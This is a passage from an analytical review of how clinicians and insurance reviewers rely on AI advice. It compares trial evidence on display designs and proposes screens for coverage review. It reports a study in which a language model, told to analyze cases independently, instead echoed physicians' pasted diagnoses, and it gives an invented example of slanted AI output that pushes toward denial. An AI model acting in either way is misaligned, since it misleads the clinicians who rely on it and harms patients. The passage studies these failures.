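Clinicians also commonly make the opposite mistake of failing to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomized trial with 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be chance. Access to the model thus helped physicians little, if at all, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

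The result doesn't prove that the physicians read good advice and rejected it, because a physician who asks a chatbot one narrow question never sees the answer it would have given to the whole case. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports more encouraging results from two later trials. In one, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about managing patients, though they took longer. In the other, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, diagnoses were better whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the physician. The physician and the AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

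In Chanda and colleagues' data, the physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right on 171 occasions, and physicians kept their wrong answer on 61 of them. They gave up a right answer after wrong advice on only 17 occasions. Under-reliance was therefore the more frequent mistake, mainly because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong.

In coverage review, the seriousness of rejecting correct AI advice depends on what the advice was. Rejecting a correct recommendation to deny a claim costs the insurer money, while rejecting a correct recommendation to approve one harms the patient. Making reviewers generally more skeptical of AI could prevent some wrong denials and cause others.

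Some clinicians are more skeptical of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked an opinion from either an AI or a person. When the opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI. Readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen setting it raised more false alarms than a human first reader.

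Some evidence also suggests that physicians in ordinary practice do not simply copy AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing patients. The researchers could not reliably distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The trial provides less evidence about whether a specialist would have caught a serious error, and the specialists could question their patients in person.

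### From diagnosis to coverage

Most of the clinicians in these experiments worked from written cases and images, without seeing the patient. An insurer's reviewer doesn't see the patient either, so in this respect the research resembles coverage review more than bedside medicine.

The amount of reading is a bigger difference. The case descriptions that Spitzer and colleagues used averaged 55 words, plus images, so a radiologist who doubted GPT-4 could reread the whole description in under half a minute. To check a summary of an eleven-day nursing-facility stay, a reviewer may need to search dozens of pages of therapy notes, and the page that matters may not be in the file. Checking therefore takes her longer, and she has more files waiting.

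She also seldom learns whether she was right. In mammography, which Taib's study examined, biopsies and later scans eventually reveal many mistakes. A medical director who wrongly denies ten days hears about it only if someone appeals. Few patients do, and she may not hear even then, because the appeal may go to someone else. An assistant that is often wrong can therefore look to her much like one that is nearly always right. The radiologists in Dratsch's study began to trust the system after ten correct suggestions, and a reviewer could develop the same trust after hundreds of wrong denials that nobody contested.

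Coverage questions also have less definite answers. Lyell and colleagues chose plainly unsafe drugs so that nobody could dispute what counted as an error. Whether a patient needs ten more days or six is a matter of degree. Advice probably influences a reviewer more when she has no firm answer of her own, but these experiments did not test that with lengths of stay.

### People who judge files

Experiments on insurance reviewers are hard to find. Some research on AI and insurance claims tests the software without any reviewer. *Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues, 2026), for example, examined whether six language models treated claimants differently by gender. The claim that wrong advice sways insurers' medical directors therefore depends mostly on inference from studies of other clinicians and of other people who decide cases on paper.

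Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied advice in public-sector decisions by having participants judge teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, and the researchers concluded that there was no automation bias. This result is consistent with the medical studies because the experiment compared two kinds of adviser. Gaube and colleagues also found that the source made no difference, but wrong advice from either source did harm.

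In a second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did not find this pattern in a later replication with civil servants, so the risk is unconfirmed but worth checking for.

Prior beliefs also mattered in *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock crime-prediction system. Officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition and were less inclined to follow those that did not. An experienced reviewer might likewise reject a recommended denial she found absurd. But if she already expects files that software did not approve to be weak, a recommended denial will confirm that belief.

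Two other experiments involve tasks more like the clinician's. In *Check the box!*, people used AI to choose which job applicants should go forward, and how thoroughly they checked its output affected the quality of their choices. In the other experiment, people screening proposals for new products or ideas went along with AI rejections of proposals that independent experts had favored. This second finding is weak evidence because it comes from a brief news item, APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*.

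These experiments don't capture the pressure of working for the company that pays the claim. Employees may lose something by disagreeing with the advice, while participants in medical trials do not. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports on an experiment by researchers at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, in which managers wanted decision-makers to follow AI advice even when it was worse than human judgment, and penalized those who didn't. These managers had no financial interest in denying anyone care. A reviewer who expects to be penalized for disagreeing may sign a denial even after she has noticed the mistake in it.

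## Experiments on how advice is presented

Wrong advice misleads even experienced clinicians, so researchers have tried changing when people see advice, what accompanies it and whether they see it at all. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for over-reliance into those that push people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help people judge how reliable the AI is. Several remedies have made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but most of those also made people less likely to accept right advice, and researchers have tested few of them thoroughly with clinicians.

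### Why agreement is a poor measure of influence

A person who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one in 93 of those cases (77.5%). That figure overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist's diagnosis without AI was also wrong, so only 12 went from right to wrong. Those 12 are still a real harm. At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses could have been right without AI, so the pathologists lost at least three in ten of the right answers they would have given in these cases.

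For this reason, many researchers record a person's answer before showing the advice, then analyze only the cases where the person and the AI disagree. The two important rates are how often people who were wrong switch to right advice and how often people who were right switch to wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues measured both for the physicians who used CORA. These rates are stricter versions of *a* and *w* because they leave out cases where the advice could not have changed anything.

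### Deciding before seeing the advice

If anchoring comes from seeing someone else's answer first, a possible remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the results, and could then revise it.

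Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's output agreed with it slightly less often than those who saw it from the start (89% of findings against 91%). They also reported fewer of the findings the AI flagged (65% against 71%). On the findings where the correct answer was most reliable, those who decided first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). The study had so few participants that these accuracy differences could be due to chance.

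The loss of accuracy when the AI was right matters because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. Alone, it classified 94% of all findings correctly, compared with 91% for radiologists who saw its results immediately and 90% for those who decided first. Radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's results, or about 5% of the judgments on which they and the AI disagreed. They seem to have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's.

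Deciding first took the radiologists no extra time, as both groups averaged a little over three minutes per X-ray. But those who decided first rated the AI as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger retest with a language model, in which physicians improved whether the AI's opinion or their own came first. The researchers customized GPT-4 to compare its own view of a case with the physician's and to criticize both. Physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the AI's view. The three-point gap was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that would lead to action, physicians who saw the AI's view first scored about nine points higher,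 a difference less likely to be due to chance.

Physicians who decided first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, but this difference was also not significant. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Among physicians who decided first, the AI's opinion raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The trial does not establish whether deciding first protects people from wrong advice, because the researchers did not insert errors into the AI's advice and the AI was usually right.

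The experiment did reveal a problem it was not designed to find. Physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but it apparently did not. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had seen only the case. Physicians who take such a list as an independent second opinion are falsely reassured. Deciding first therefore works as intended only if the software keeps the physician's answer from the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested this effect directly by giving a language model a clinician's argument for a diagnosis and recording whether the model changed its own.

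Some physicians already prefer this order. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, trainees in general practice in Germany described forming their own view and then checking it with a language model. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." But the trainee was describing an intention, and physicians' opinions of advice have poorly predicted how much it influences them.

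Advice may also help more when it is shown early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software whose suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. This is consistent with Fogliato's study, in which radiologists rarely changed their minds. People who commit to a judgment early are less likely to be swayed by advice, whether it is right or wrong.

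### Delays and advice on request

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) starts from the idea that people form a rough opinion of how good an AI is and then follow its advice out of habit, seldom analyzing each recommendation. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this habit at the moment of decision.

In one experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. One forcing design made participants wait 30 seconds for the advice, another showed it only if they clicked a button, and a third asked for their own answer first. Other participants saw the advice immediately, with an explanation.

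| Result | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forced reflection more than tripled the share of right answers, though participants still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. These averages suggest that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which canceled most of the gain. Results for the three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show whether a delay, a button or a prior answer works best.

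Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An insurer that chose its review screen by surveying its medical directors could easily pick the one that led them to make the most mistakes when the AI was wrong.

When the AI was wrong, the designs significantly improved performance on the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, only for participants who enjoy effortful thinking. Those participants and the others improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient.

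The evidence for delays and buttons comes mainly from lay people doing short tasks, and it may not carry over to clinicians. In the first trial by Qazi's group, physicians chose whether to open ChatGPT's recommendations, but errors planted in them still lowered the physicians' scores, so having to click to see advice does not ensure that people read it critically. Buçinca's participants also finished in about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether a delay keeps working. A medical director who meets the same 30-second pause on every file may learn to use it for other tasks, such as answering email.

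### Explanations

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people spot an AI's wrong recommendations by revealing bad reasoning. They used three sets of tasks and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but adding explanations did not increase that gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

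One reason may be that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence and do not examine its content. The physicians who used CORA seem to have been more sensible, trusting answers that they thought the citations supported. This was reasonable on average. When most of the physicians judging a question thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they did not. But the policy failed when a citation appeared to support a wrong answer.

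The best evidence in favor of explanations comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who compared radiologists without AI to three groups given advice from GPT-4. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. The plain diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

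Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists' answers matched its diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, roughly as often as with the plain diagnosis, so the reasoning did not make wrong advice easier to resist. When GPT-4 was right, radiologists agreed with it more often with step-by-step reasoning (91% to 94%, against 81% to 90%). Asking for reasoning also made GPT-4 right more often, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. In an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, although that analysis excluded the cases where the format could matter most.

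The comparison with the ranked list is more convincing, because radiologists agreed with the list's wrong first entry far more often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians stop searching for a sixth option because a list of five looks complete. The step-by-step reasoning and the list also take more reading, averaging 189 and 209 words, compared with 63 for the plain output.

Choosing which explanations to show may work better than showing all of them. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm selected which of a language model's analyses people saw while they predicted strangers' incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Accuracy improved in both tasks. But the method has to predict how each analysis will affect the person, which is easier when lay people are judging short profiles than when a physician is working from a long chart.

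### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a more radical change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most systems recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. In what he calls evaluative AI, the person chooses a hypothesis and the system supplies the evidence for and against it. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend any. For the woman with the broken hip, the reviewer could ask what supports ten more days in the facility and what supports sending her home, and the system would list the evidence for each without recommending either.

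*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments that compared showing people evidence on both sides with giving them a recommendation plus explanation, and with giving them an explanation alone. People who saw evidence on both sides made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but relied on it slightly too little when it was right. They also paid more attention to the evidence and less to their own background knowledge, which could be a drawback with experts, who are consulted for that knowledge.

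According to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the approach did not lengthen decisions in those experiments. No group worked without AI, so the experiments could not show whether the evidence was better than no help. No group saw the evidence together with a recommendation either, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from leaving the recommendation out.

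Research in clinics has mostly examined what users need. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), which draws on a longitudinal clinical case study, argues that defending a recommendation can push clinicians to accept it without question or reject it outright. A case study cannot measure how much evaluative AI reduces this risk.

Removing the single recommendation may also not be enough if the format still favors one answer, as the ranked lists in Spitzer's experiment did. Lists of evidence could mislead in the same way if the side the AI favors comes first or is longer.

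### Confidence in numbers and in words

One display in an early experiment by Buçinca and colleagues added the AI's percentage confidence to its explanation whenever the AI was unsure. This should tell people which recommendations to check, but participants who saw the percentage did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

Fogliato and colleagues found a possible reason. Their interface gave a percentage for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or higher. Radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately reported 20% of findings with a confidence of 55% to 59%, and 48% of findings between 60% and 65%. A few points of confidence cannot justify more than doubling the rate, so the radiologists evidently paid more attention to the triangle than to the number. The difference was smaller (25% against 40%) among radiologists who decided before seeing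 the AI's results.

Words such as "likely" leave the strength of advice unclear. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged from an image whether someone was over 21, with advice from an AI that said which answer was more likely. To use this advice correctly, a person needs to know how much more often the AI answers "over 21" for people who are over 21 than for people who are not. The experiment suggests that people given advice in words do not treat it as a signal of known strength. It did not test different wordings, so it does not show which phrase would work best.

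Trials with clinicians have had conflicting results. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, about an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. They benefited most when they were uncertain and the AI was confident. Uncertain AI output made their readings worse. A probability near 50% accurately conveys the AI's uncertainty, but it gives the radiologist more to consider without helping her decide.

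By contrast, in a trial of behavioral nudges by Qazi's group, cues about the accuracy of ChatGPT's advice raised physicians' scores. Such cues can help only if they reflect how accurate the advice is, and a model that is confidently wrong would produce misleading ones.

Training may change how clinicians use numerical risk estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents judged written breast-imaging cases with AI risk estimates, and the more advanced residents showed much less automation bias. The size of that difference is very uncertain because the study had so few participants.

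### Advice only some of the time

An AI can withhold doubtful advice instead of labeling it as doubtful. This may reduce wrong denials, partly because the reviewer sees fewer wrong recommendations. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommended denials are wrong and the reviewer accepts 35% of the wrong ones, resulting in 35 wrong denials. If the AI withholds 150 recommendations, including 60 of the wrong ones, 40 wrong recommendations remain. At the same acceptance rate, those would lead to 14 wrong denials.

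Withholding advice on the other 60 cases helps only if the reviewer decides them well on her own. She may also trust the remaining advice more, because she thinks the assistant gives advice only when its confidence is high. If her acceptance of wrong advice rose to 60%, she would sign 24 wrong denials instead of 14.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how withholding advice affects trust in an AI. Their analysis covered 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions and never learned whether they had been right. The AI advised one group on every decision. It told the other group that it would advise when its input was likely to help, then withheld advice on two decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

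Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance of the AI's later advice was 53% if the AI had withheld some earlier advice and 38% if it had not. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68% and 73%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who rated their skills highly also found the work less taxing when the AI sometimes withheld advice. When it always gave advice, their acceptance declined as the decisions went on, even though the advice stayed good.

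This is promising because an insurer's medical directors probably resemble the confident group. But the AI in the experiment withheld advice at random, so participants who trusted it more were responding to a false claim that it was selective about when to give advice. The same claim could raise acceptance of wrong advice just as much, and the experiment could not detect that because the AI was never wrong.

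The decline in acceptance also matters for the other remedies. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI results because weighing them against their own judgment was too burdensome. A remedy that adds a step to every file adds to that burden. Rajpurkar's proposal would reduce it by letting the AI handle the cases where its confidence is high and showing its advice on the rest only to clinicians who are unsure. Under laws that reserve denials to a clinician, the AI could handle a case alone only when approving the claim.

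### A second voice that disagrees

An adviser is easier to doubt when another adviser contradicts it. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had online participants in Japan predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend and whether people on a speed date wanted to meet again. Participants answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Participants gave more accurate answers with three AIs than with one in the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task, but not in the reoffending task. Five AIs did not improve accuracy further.

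The panels of three also show what happens when one AI dissents. The table shows how often participants who first disagreed with the majority changed their answer to match it.

| Task | Right majority: all three agree | Right majority: one dissents | Wrong majority: all three agree | Wrong majority: one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
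| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

Participants accepted both wrong and right advice much less often when an AI dissented. When participants had initially disagreed with the majority, their final accuracy was no better with a dissenter, and in the income task it was significantly worse. Dissent arose when the AIs happened to differ, probably on harder cases, rather than by random assignment, so the difficulty of those cases may explain some of the drop.

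In a debate, the second AI argues for the opposite answer rather than just reporting a different one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19, with participants who held either mainstream or skeptical views. The share of correct judgments rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two AIs. It fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single AI adviser. The single adviser tended to make people more confident whether they were right or wrong, and fewer people abandoned correct judgments after a debate than after a session with the single adviser.

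This is among the more encouraging results for any remedy because people became more accurate overall, not just more skeptical. But public claims about COVID-19 have settled answers that one side of a debate can cite. There may be no settled answer to whether a patient needs ten more days in a nursing facility, and a reviewer could spend time reading two well-written arguments and be no closer to a decision.

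Insurers could not safely use AI judges in place of people to test debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debates did not make AI judges more accurate. Judges that started with false beliefs were right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% afterwards.

### How the methods compare

The ratings below refer to the experiments described here. "Wrong advice" and "right advice" mean how readily people accept each.

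| Method | Wrong advice | Right advice | Time cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Slightly lower | Slightly lower | None to about 90 seconds per case | Moderate: two studies of clinicians, only one of which measured responses to wrong advice |
| Delay or advice on request | Lower | Probably slightly lower | 30 seconds for the delay tested | Weak for clinicians: mainly one lay experiment |
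| Explanations | Higher or unchanged | Higher | About three times as much text | Moderate: lay and clinician studies, with results that depend on format |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Lower | Slightly lower | None found | Weak for clinicians: lay experiments |
| Displayed confidence | Unclear | Unclear | Probably small | Mixed: clinician studies conflict |
| Selective advice | Not tested | Higher among self-rated experts, possibly lower among others | Probably saves time | Weak: one lay experiment with an AI that was never wrong |
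| One dissenting AI | Much lower | Much lower | More to read | Weak: lay participants, and dissent not random |
| Debate between AIs | Probably lower | Unclear, but overall accuracy higher | More to read | Weak for clinicians: lay experiments on public claims |

A method that reduces acceptance of wrong advice can still lead reviewers to make fewer correct decisions if it also reduces acceptance of right advice. Suppose a share *p* of recommendations is right, and a method lowers acceptance of right advice by *x* percentage points and of wrong advice by *y* points. Reviewers then make more correct decisions only if (1 − *p*) × *y* is greater than *p* × *x*. If nine in ten recommendations are right, acceptance of wrong advice has to fall by more than nine points for every point lost on right advice. There was no evidence that any of the methods that lowered both achieved this ratio.

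That sum counts all mistakes equally, but most people would weigh them differently in coverage review. Signing a wrong denial usually does more harm than overturning a right one, so a regulator might reasonably accept more than one right denial being overturned for each wrong one stopped. Even so, a uniform drop in agreement is a poor way to protect patients, because it has the same effect as rejecting recommendations at random. If nine in ten recommended denials are right, reviewers overturn nine right ones for every wrong one they stop.

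Reliance becomes more appropriate only when the gap widens between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. When one AI dissented, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants switched to right advice only two to six percentage points more often than to wrong advice. They had become harder to persuade, but their agreement still depended little on whether the advice was right.

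## What the assistant should show, say and withhold

No format researchers have tested reliably leads people to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, so an insurer has to choose among imperfect designs. Five proposals cover most of the options, and they differ in what the reviewer sees when she opens a file that software has not already approved.

| Proposal | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
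| Approve or refer | The file, and never a recommended denial |
| No AI on complex cases | The file, with no AI summary or recommendation |
| Evidence without a verdict | The coverage criteria and the findings that bear on each |
| Recommendation second | The assistant's recommendation, but only after she has recorded her own view |
| Open recommendation | A recommendation from the start, with reasons and a level of confidence |

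### Software that may only approve or refer

Under the approve-or-refer rule, the assistant approves requests that clearly meet the criteria and passes the rest to the reviewer. Because it never recommends a denial, it cannot persuade a reviewer to deny a request. The insurer also keeps most of the savings, since it approves most requests.

The obvious drawback is wrong approvals. Nobody appeals an approval, so the insurer would have to check samples of approved claims to learn how often its software approves unnecessary care.

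A less obvious problem is that a reviewer can infer something about a case from the referral alone. Suppose 930 of 1,000 requests qualify for coverage. If the software correctly approves 700 of them, 230 of the 300 referred requests still qualify, or 77%. If better software correctly approves 900, only 30 of the 100 referred requests qualify, or 30%. So as the software gets better at approving requests, a referral without comment more closely resembles a recommendation to deny. Bair raises a similar concern that the software in WISeR could become the default gatekeeper by sorting files for extra scrutiny and flagging what seems to be missing, even though nobody calls it "denial automation".

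The wording of a referral therefore matters. "Referred: criterion 2 not met" amounts to recommending denial, whereas a reviewer who reads "Referred: no home assessment in the file" learns only what to look for. An insurer could also refer some requests that the software would have approved, so that reviewers could infer less from a referral, but those patients would wait for an answer they could have had at once.

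### Clinicians who work without AI on complex cases

Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses complex ones without a summary or recommended denial from an AI. They think thorough human review is necessary before a denial, "even if less time is saved".

The best reason to withhold AI summaries from reviewers is that a summary can leave something out, and a reviewer can't spot the omission without reading the file herself. The rule is also simple to state, because it depends only on whether the screen showed an AI summary.

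There is little direct evidence, however. According to Becker's *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, the Stanford researchers acknowledge that no studies have compared denials or wrongful denials in reviews with and without AI. Their proposal is a precaution, and it could backfire if reviewers don't get more time. A 60-page file with 300 words on each page takes 75 minutes to read at four words a second. A reviewer with ten minutes will skim, and may miss a page that a decent summary would have mentioned.

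Longer reviews cost money, though perhaps less than insurers would suggest. Suppose working without AI added 20 minutes to each of the 4.1 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2024. That would take nearly 1.4 million hours, or the full-time work of about 660 physicians. At an assumed $150 an hour, each denial would cost $50 more, almost certainly less than one day in a nursing facility. The true total would be higher because reviewers also read files that they end up approving.

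If insurers don't hire those physicians, patients wait longer, which can harm them. *AI Use in Prior Authorization* (Kannry, Koski and Toscos, 2026) cites a systematic review of 25 studies, 20 of which reported that prior authorization delayed care or left gaps in treatment. Twelve of those 20 also reported adverse events as a result. WISeR, which does use AI, has also been slow for some people. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients describe the pilot as "horrendous" and full of red tape.

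The rule also needs clearer boundaries. If the insurer decides which requests count as complex, it can shrink the category until the rule protects hardly anyone. It would be safer to count a request as complex whenever software does not approve it. The rule should probably allow a search tool that finds every mention of "stairs", because the reviewer chooses what to look for and gets pages instead of a conclusion. The rule would not remove AI from the file altogether, because hospitals and clinicians use it to prepare their requests, as KFF notes. The first page the reviewer reads may therefore be an AI-written case for coverage.

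### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can save the reviewer most of that reading by quoting each coverage criterion and listing the findings for and against, without telling her what to conclude. This is close to what Miller calls evaluative AI. The reviewer still has to weigh the findings, a task the law reserves for her.

This design loses some accuracy when the assistant would have weighed the evidence better than the medical director. For example, the assistant might recognize that two minor findings together point to a serious risk of falling. If it is only allowed to list the findings, a medical director who trained in another field could miss the connection.

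The assistant still influences the reviewer without giving a verdict, because it chooses which six findings to show out of perhaps two hundred. A list with five findings against coverage and one in favor is hardly neutral. Sometimes the file is that lopsided, but the reviewer can't tell whether the imbalance comes from the patient's condition or from the selection. This design therefore depends heavily on the assistant rarely leaving out a page that matters.

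### A recommendation after the reviewer's own view

Asking the reviewer to commit to a conclusion first creates a record of what she thought before the assistant could influence her. That record is useful to an insurer in Arizona, where a medical director must exercise independent judgment. It also makes disagreement informative, so when the reviewer and the assistant separately reach different conclusions, somebody should look at the file again.

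The experiments with clinicians suggest that deciding before seeing the advice may take longer and lead people to keep their first answer even when the advice is right. A hurried reviewer could also type "not necessary" in the box just to see the recommendation.

A one-sided version would keep most of the benefit. The assistant would comment only when the reviewer proposes a denial and it finds support for coverage in the file. Suppose her first views include 60 wrong denials and 60 wrong approvals, the assistant's comments would lead her to correct half of each, and a wrong denial does nine times as much harm as a wrong approval. Correcting 30 wrong denials then avoids 270 units of harm, while correcting 30 wrong approvals avoids only 30. An assistant that comments only on denials therefore provides 90% of the total benefit and can never turn an approval into a denial. However, reviewers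 might learn that only denials bring an argument and start approving doubtful requests to save themselves trouble, at a cost to premium payers.

### An open recommendation

The case for having the assistant openly recommend a decision is stronger than critics of insurers usually acknowledge. If the assistant has in effect reached a conclusion, that conclusion may shape what it shows, and hiding it makes the influence harder to detect. Auditors can later compare an explicit recommendation with the right answer. Clinicians also often fail to use good advice, and a reviewer who never sees a correct recommendation to approve may deny care the patient should get.

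But a recommended denial at the top of the screen also invites rubber-stamping, and adding a confidence figure may not help, because its usefulness depends on its source. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) compares two sources of confidence scores in a different medical task, sorting a patient's treatment history into successive lines of therapy. In a simulation, the researchers used the scores to decide which of a language model's answers physicians should check. Bringing the remaining errors down to 5% took 28% less checking when the scores came from physicians' decisions in similar cases than when the model rated its own confidence.

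An insurer can't simply copy that method, because some of its reviewers' past decisions were wrong. If a tool trained on those decisions gives 92% confidence in a denial, that may mean only that the insurer denied 92% of similar requests. To make the figure meaningful, the insurer would need a set of files that independent clinicians had judged.

These arguments favor having software approve the clear cases and a reviewer decide the rest. The assistant shows the reviewer the criteria and evidence without a verdict. She records her view, and the assistant comments only if she proposes to deny care that the file seems to support. An insurer that can't show how often its evidence lists omit important pages should instead follow Mello and colleagues and have the reviewer work from the file.

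### One file, two screens

In this invented case, an 84-year-old man is on day 17 of a nursing-facility stay after a stroke. The facility asks his Medicare Advantage insurer to cover seven more days. A predictive model had projected a 16-day stay, but a therapist's note from day 16 supports a longer one. The two coverage criteria are simplified.

| Part of the screen | Poor output | Better output |
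|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Recommend denial of days 18–24. Confidence: 92%." | "Request: coverage for days 18–24." |
| Projected stay | "Patient has exceeded his projected stay of 16 days." | Nothing |
| First criterion | "Does not meet criteria for continued skilled care." | "Criterion 1: 'The patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day.' In force since January 1, 2026." |
| Evidence for coverage | "Therapy notes reviewed." | "For: On day 16 he needed hands-on help to stand up and to climb three steps. His therapist expects him to manage alone after 7 to 10 more days of daily therapy (page 31)." |
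| Evidence against coverage | "Walks 150 feet with a walker and is doing well." | "Against: On day 14 he walked 150 feet with a walker and no other help (page 27)." |
| Second criterion | "Appropriate for a lower level of care." | "Criterion 2: 'The patient cannot practicably receive this care outside a facility.' For: He lives alone (page 4). Against: His daughter lives nearby (page 6)." |
| Missing records | "No documented barriers to discharge." | "Not in the file: a home assessment, whether his daughter can help him, and occupational therapy notes after day 13." |
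| Next step | "Denial letter ready. Click to sign and send." | "Approve, ask for the missing records, or deny. To deny, name the unmet criterion and give your reasons." |

Much of the poor output is literally true. He did walk 150 feet, and the file documents no barriers to discharge. But nobody has assessed his home, so the output presents a missing record as a point against him. It also reduces page 31, the most important page in the file, to "Therapy notes reviewed", which gives the reviewer no reason to open it.

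The line about his projected stay also contains a statistical mistake. Suppose that, of 100 similar patients, 60 left within 16 days, after ten days on average, and 40 stayed longer, leaving after 25 days on average. The average for all 100 is 16 days. But by day 17 this man belongs with the 40, so the projection made at admission is out of date, and his expected departure, based on the same data, is around day 25. The original projection may also have been too short from the start if insurers ended coverage for some of the earlier patients before they were ready to leave.

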